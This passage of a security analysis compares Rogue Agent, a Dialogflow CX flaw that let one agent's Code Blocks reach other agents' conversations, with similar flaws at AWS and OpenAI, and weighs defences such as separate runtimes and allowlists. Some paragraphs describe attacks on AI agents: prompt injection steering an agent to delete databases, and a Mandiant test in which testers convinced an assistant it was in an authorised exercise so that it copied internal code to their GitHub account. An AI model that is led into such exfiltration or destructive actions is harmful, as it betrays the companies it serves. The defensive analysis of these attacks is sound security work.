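### Which case is closest to Rogue Agent?

The AgentCore starter toolkit is the closest case because, as in Dialogflow CX, an attacker who started with one agent could then reach the conversations of the same customer's other agents. The insurer's claims bot would have been at risk from its opening-hours bot on either platform.

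The causes were different, though. The toolkit explicitly gave each agent permission to reach the others, and a customer could have discovered this by reading the role. In Dialogflow CX, the problem wasn't visible in the settings. AWS customers could fix the problem themselves by writing a narrower role, but Google customers had to wait for Google to fix it.

Rogue Agent required permission to edit a playbook, whereas the AgentCore attack required control of a working agent. Someone without a login might have been able to gain that control through planted text if the agent was easy to trick, but Unit 42's report on the toolkit focuses on what an attacker could do after gaining control.

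The flaw Tenable found is closer in other ways, since it involved the same product and a similar permission. But it let an editor start other programs rather than read other agents' conversations. The ChatGPT flaw is the most similar in its use of a shared runtime, but the attacker also had to influence the victim's model.

None of the other cases had all four features that made Rogue Agent possible. A company that checked its platform for any one of these other flaws could still have missed Rogue Agent.

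### How much can these cases prove?

These flaws are good evidence that the fault recurs across vendors. Google, AWS and OpenAI have all run agents or their code with weaker boundaries than customers could reasonably expect. These companies have large security teams and different products, so a single careless engineer or an unusual feature of Dialogflow is unlikely to be the cause.

The companies that reported these flaws sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in publishing alarming results. But the vendors' responses support most of the findings. Google paid Tenable, AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's attack, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the service Check Point identified. The vendors sometimes disputed how serious a problem was or whether it counted as a flaw, but the published accounts do not show them denying that the behaviour existed.

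The cases cannot show what proportion of agent platforms have such flaws. Researchers who found serious flaws in six platforms would publish six reports whether they had examined ten platforms or 300. The rate among the platforms examined would be 60% in the first case and 2% in the second, but someone who saw only the reports could not tell which was correct.

Researchers also have good reasons to favor popular products, new features, companies that pay for reports, and places where somebody has already found a weakness. At least three security firms have published findings about AgentCore. Dialogflow CX has at least five published flaws, counting the three with CVEs, the one Tenable published, and Rogue Agent. Both products may be unusually weak, or they may have attracted more attention than their competitors.

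Researchers have also found flaws in ChatGPT. Check Point reported some in March and September, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covered another in November, which OpenAI had also fixed. A less popular chatbot might have just as many flaws that no one has looked for.

Failed attempts would help to correct this bias, but researchers seldom publish them. A partial exception is Unit 42's test of a feature that lets several agents work together in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that includes AgentCore. According to a summary on daily.dev, the researchers found no vulnerabilities in Bedrock itself. However, they tricked the agents' models, and that successful attack gave them more reason to publish than a team that found nothing would have had.

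Ranking vendors by the number of cases in the table would therefore be a mistake. Microsoft's absence from the table is not evidence that the company isolates agents better. Its Copilot assistant and Semantic Kernel framework have also had serious flaws, although the known attacks on them relied on tricking a model.

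## What would prevent a flaw of this kind?

Rogue Agent would not have spread if each agent had had its own runtime, or if customers' code had been unable to change system files. Only Google could have made these changes, but customers could have contained the flaw by keeping sensitive agents in separate projects. The remaining defences would have reduced the number of possible attackers, limited what an intruder could steal, or made an attack easier to notice.

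| Defence | Cause it removes | Would it have stopped the spread between agents? | Main cost | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runtime for each agent | Agents sharing a runtime | Yes | Slower starts and more computing | Google |
| Protected system files | Code that could alter Google's component | Yes, by the route Varonis described | Engineering work | Google |
| No open route to the internet | The way around the service perimeter | No, but stealing conversations would have been harder | Less freedom for developers | Google |
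| No access to cloud credentials | The exposed Google token | No | Engineering work | Google |
| Separate permission for code | Text editors who could also run Python | No, but fewer people could have tried | More coordination between colleagues | Google |
| Runtime logs that customers can read | Changes that customers could not see | No, but someone might have noticed | Storage, and more private data to protect | Google |
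| Separate projects | Sensitive agents sharing a runtime with others | Yes | More administration | The customer |

### Separate runtimes

The simplest way to separate agents is to give each one its own container. However, containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a bug in the kernel affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. A stronger sandbox, gVisor, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and checks the code's requests before they reach the real one. A small virtual machine is stronger still because it has its own kernel.

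Google could have separated the agents with the virtual machine technology that Cloud Run already uses to keep instances apart. But it would have had to run more instances, which takes time and money.

The extra time is usually short compared with the time a language model takes to reply. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in health care, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed some file reading by 20 to 40%. Users would hardly have noticed either delay, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*.

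*Sandlock* (2026) argues that a container or small virtual machine can add disproportionate overhead to Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds. Many Code Blocks are probably about that short. If a virtual machine took 200 milliseconds to start, starting it would take four times as long as running the code. *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into the Linux kernel, but the programs it confines still share that kernel.

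The objection matters most if the provider starts a new runtime for every message. Suppose a customer receives ten replies, each after 1.5 seconds, and a runtime takes 0.3 seconds to start. Starting one runtime per conversation would add 2% to the customer's total wait, while starting one per reply would add 20%.

A start of 0.3 seconds is realistic if the provider prepares for it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a sandbox took to become ready for code that used large Python packages. It took 17.4 seconds when the machine first had to download everything, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Google's documentation lists only three packages for Code Blocks, so a Dialogflow runtime's start time should be closer to that of the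 snapshot.

Separate runtimes are cheap if they start on demand, but can become expensive if the provider keeps them all running to avoid delays. Google's prices for Vertex AI Agent Engine give a rough idea of the cost. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Builder release notes* list early 2025 prices of $0.0994 an hour for a processor and $0.0105 an hour for a gibibyte of memory. At those rates, keeping one of each running all year would cost about $963 per agent, or nearly $29,000 for 30 agents. A million runs of one second each would cost about $31. Google has since lowered its prices, and its own costs are presumably lower still.

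A provider can go further and give each conversation its own runtime. A harmful change to the runtime would then disappear when the conversation ended. To affect the next conversation, an intruder would have to leave harmful code in the playbook, where others working on the agent could find it. This measure would not separate the agents any better, however.

### Protected system files

Google could have kept the shared runtime and stopped Code Blocks from changing its component by running customers' code under an account with fewer rights and making the system files read-only. Google would then have had to check that existing chatbots still worked, but the restrictions would have cost little to run.

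Protecting files from changes would have blocked the only route between agents that Varonis described, but Google would also have had to protect everything else the agents shared. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them, even if nobody can change a file.

Separate runtimes are the better main defence because they don't require engineers to think of everything two agents might share. Read-only files are still worth having in case the separation fails.

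### No open route to the internet or to credentials

Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped an intruder from bypassing the service perimeter. It would not have isolated the agents from one another, so an intruder could still have put false messages into other agents' conversations, but collecting the replies would have been much harder.

Developers who followed Google's documentation and used tools to reach outside services should have little code to change. Anyone who relied on the undocumented connection would have had to rewrite their code.

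Some code needs internet access, which a provider can limit to a list of approved destinations, called an allowlist. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a newer service in which network access is off by default and the developer can add an allowlist.

An allowlist can still be too broad. In *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a company's internal AI assistant. The company's allowlist included GitHub, a website where developers store code. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and it copied sensitive internal code to a GitHub account that they, not the company, controlled.

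Blocking Code Blocks from the metadata server, which gave out the Google tokens, would have denied customers' code a credential it had no reason to hold. It would not have affected the spread between agents. The main drawback is again the engineering work, because Google's own software may need a different way to prove its identity.

### A separate permission for code

If adding a Code Block had required a separate permission, people who only edited text could not have used the flaw. Suppose that only three of the 19 people who could edit the insurer's bots, one for each bot, needed to write code. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, as in the earlier example, the separate permission would have reduced the chance of a thief getting at least one account that could use the flaw from about 17% to about 3%.

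That is a large reduction for a change to the access rules alone. But the change wouldn't have helped at a company where every editor was also a developer. Text editing could also still do harm, because someone who can rewrite a playbook's instructions can tell the model to ask customers for information it shouldn't have.

The main drawback is that dividing instructions and code between colleagues would be awkward, but a company could avoid this by giving its developers both permissions.

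### Logs that customers can read

Better logs could have shortened an attack and helped customers find out afterwards whether one had happened, though they would not have stopped an intruder. The most useful logs would have recorded changes to system files, connections to outside servers, and the full text of each version of a Code Block. The full text would have let an investigator read code that someone had since removed.

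Only the provider can record what happens inside its runtime, and it has to keep the records where the customer's code cannot reach them. Otherwise an intruder who controls the runtime could change them. *Tracekit Box* describes an earlier system that works this way for AI agents, passing a record of every tool call through a component outside the agent's control.

Logs become more important if the provider also uses short-lived runtimes, because deleting a runtime after each conversation removes evidence of an intrusion along with the intruder's changes.

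Logs take up storage, and someone has to spend time reading them. Code and error messages can also contain private information, so a company that collects more of them has more to protect.

### Google's newer sandbox

Google already sells a service with several of these defences, Agent Engine Code Execution, which lets an agent run code in a sandbox. Google released a preview on 10 September 2025, about two months before Varonis reported Rogue Agent, and made the service generally available on 18 February 2026. Google Cloud describes the service in *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* and *Code Execution*.

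According to Google Cloud, each sandbox is isolated, with a limited file system and no network access. Developers cannot install their own software packages. *Introducing Code Execution*, a post on Google's developer forum, adds that the code cannot reach the metadata service. These restrictions would have prevented the two lesser weaknesses that Varonis reported, even in a shared Dialogflow runtime. A separate sandbox for each agent would have stopped the main attack.

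The way an agent uses the sandbox is safer too. The agent sends in code and any files it needs, and gets back the output. A Code Block, by contrast, could read the conversation and send replies as the agent. Developers rely on those abilities, so Google could not simply have moved Code Blocks into the newer sandbox.

Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle, since Google Cloud says developers can create a sandbox and run code in it in under a second. Google Cloud has charged customers for what they use since 11 February 2026.

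The sandboxes can keep their memory for up to 14 days, so that a later run can build on an earlier one. This is useful for a long analysis, but a developer who used one sandbox for several agents would bring back some of the sharing that caused Rogue Agent. Developers should give each agent its own sandbox, and they can also set a shorter time limit.

These are also Google's own descriptions, not test results, and researchers had found ways around similar protections promised for Code Blocks and Amazon's sandbox. A customer with very sensitive data should want to see an independent test of Code Execution before relying on it.

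The newer service shows that Google knew how to build a more restricted environment before Varonis reported the flaw. But Google has not said that it used the same design to repair Dialogflow CX, so we can't infer from the newer service what environment Code Blocks run in now.

### What customers can do

Customers control who can edit their agents, how they review changes, and which agents share a project. They could not fix the runtime, and it would be unfair to blame them for trusting a limit that Google had told them how to set.

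Separate projects offer the most protection. If the insurer had given each bot its own project, only the two people who edited the claims bot could have reached it. With the same invented figures, the chance that a thief gets a suitable login within a year falls from 17% to 2%.

The insurer would then have to maintain three sets of roles and log settings instead of one, and perhaps three service perimeters. A program that connects to all three bots, such as the company's website, would need access to each project. If a bot is already in use, moving it also means testing its connections again. None of this is difficult, but each extra project is another place where someone can forget to remove a former employee's access.

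As a compromise, the insurer could move only the claims bot and leave the other two together. This would protect the medical details with one extra project, but 17 people could still interfere with the staff bot, which answers questions about pay. The insurer would have to decide whether the staff bot was sensitive enough to justify a third project.

Larger companies don't need a project for every agent either. Of the 30 agents in the earlier example, only three used Code Blocks, so the company could have contained Rogue Agent by separating those three.

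Google has repaired the flaw, but keeping an important agent in a separate project from other teams' agents is still worth considering. Agents in the same project may still share a runtime, and other flaws in Dialogflow CX have also let people do more than their permissions allowed. Separation would reduce the damage from another flaw of this kind.

Limiting edit rights takes less work. eWeek advises companies to identify which people and service accounts can update playbooks and to remove that access from any that don't need it. Administrators who share an agent from its settings page in Google Cloud can also set an expiry date for the role. The bank could have done this for the contractor who was improving its mortgage agent, instead of relying on someone to remember to remove the role when the contract ended.

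Code review works best before the code runs. A company can ask a second developer to approve each Code Block, as many do for other software, but anyone with the edit permission can still save a change without approval. To enforce the rule, the company could give that permission only to an account that publishes approved changes. This would slow down small corrections, so it makes more sense for a bot that handles injuries than for one that gives opening hours.

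eWeek also suggests that companies check whether several agents share the infrastructure that runs them. Dialogflow customers would have to ask Google, which could help by publishing the answer.

### What Google and NIST recommend

Google published general advice on securing AI agents seven weeks after it announced Code Blocks. Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, summarises it in three principles: people must clearly control an agent, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe what it does. The second principle includes least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access it needs. Chuvakin writes that security leaders are often surprised by how much such a "1980s-style" control can help secure modern agents.

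Dialogflow CX did not meet the last two principles. Code Blocks could change Google's own software, which no chatbot needed to do, and customers could not see when this happened. Google would probably have prevented the flaw if it had applied its own advice to the runtime.

However, the advice is mostly about what an agent's model might do. In Chuvakin's main example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but planted text makes it try to delete every database. A separate program checks the action against fixed rules and blocks it. Chuvakin does not discuss agents whose code shares a runtime. A check on what the model tries to do would not have detected one developer's code changing the software that another agent runs on.

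Mandiant's more recent findings are more relevant to Rogue Agent. Pogorelec reports that Mandiant's testers often get into companies' AI systems through prompt injection, but also find improper file permissions and inadequate access controls, both of which Rogue Agent involved.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should identify AI agents and control their access. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project on this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how an agent should prove its identity, how to give it only the access it needs, and how to keep tamper-proof records.

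This draft mainly asks questions, so it gives companies little to follow yet. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, NIST used them to warn that many of the problems with agents "have plagued identity management systems for decades". On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE, the NIST centre running the work, still invites comments and describes the project as a possibility. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft used "AI".

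Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how to enforce this. That is the closest they come to addressing code from several agents in one runtime. Rogue Agent is a good reason to ask their question, because giving two agents different identities does little good if the code of one can change the software that runs the other.

The project may not cover customer-service chatbots at first, either. Booth and colleagues plan to start with agents that companies use internally, for example to manage calendars or develop software, and say later stages could include public-facing agents.

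NIST is preparing sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. The second set would be a sensible place to require isolation between agents, if it also covers agents that run in the same environment but never work together.
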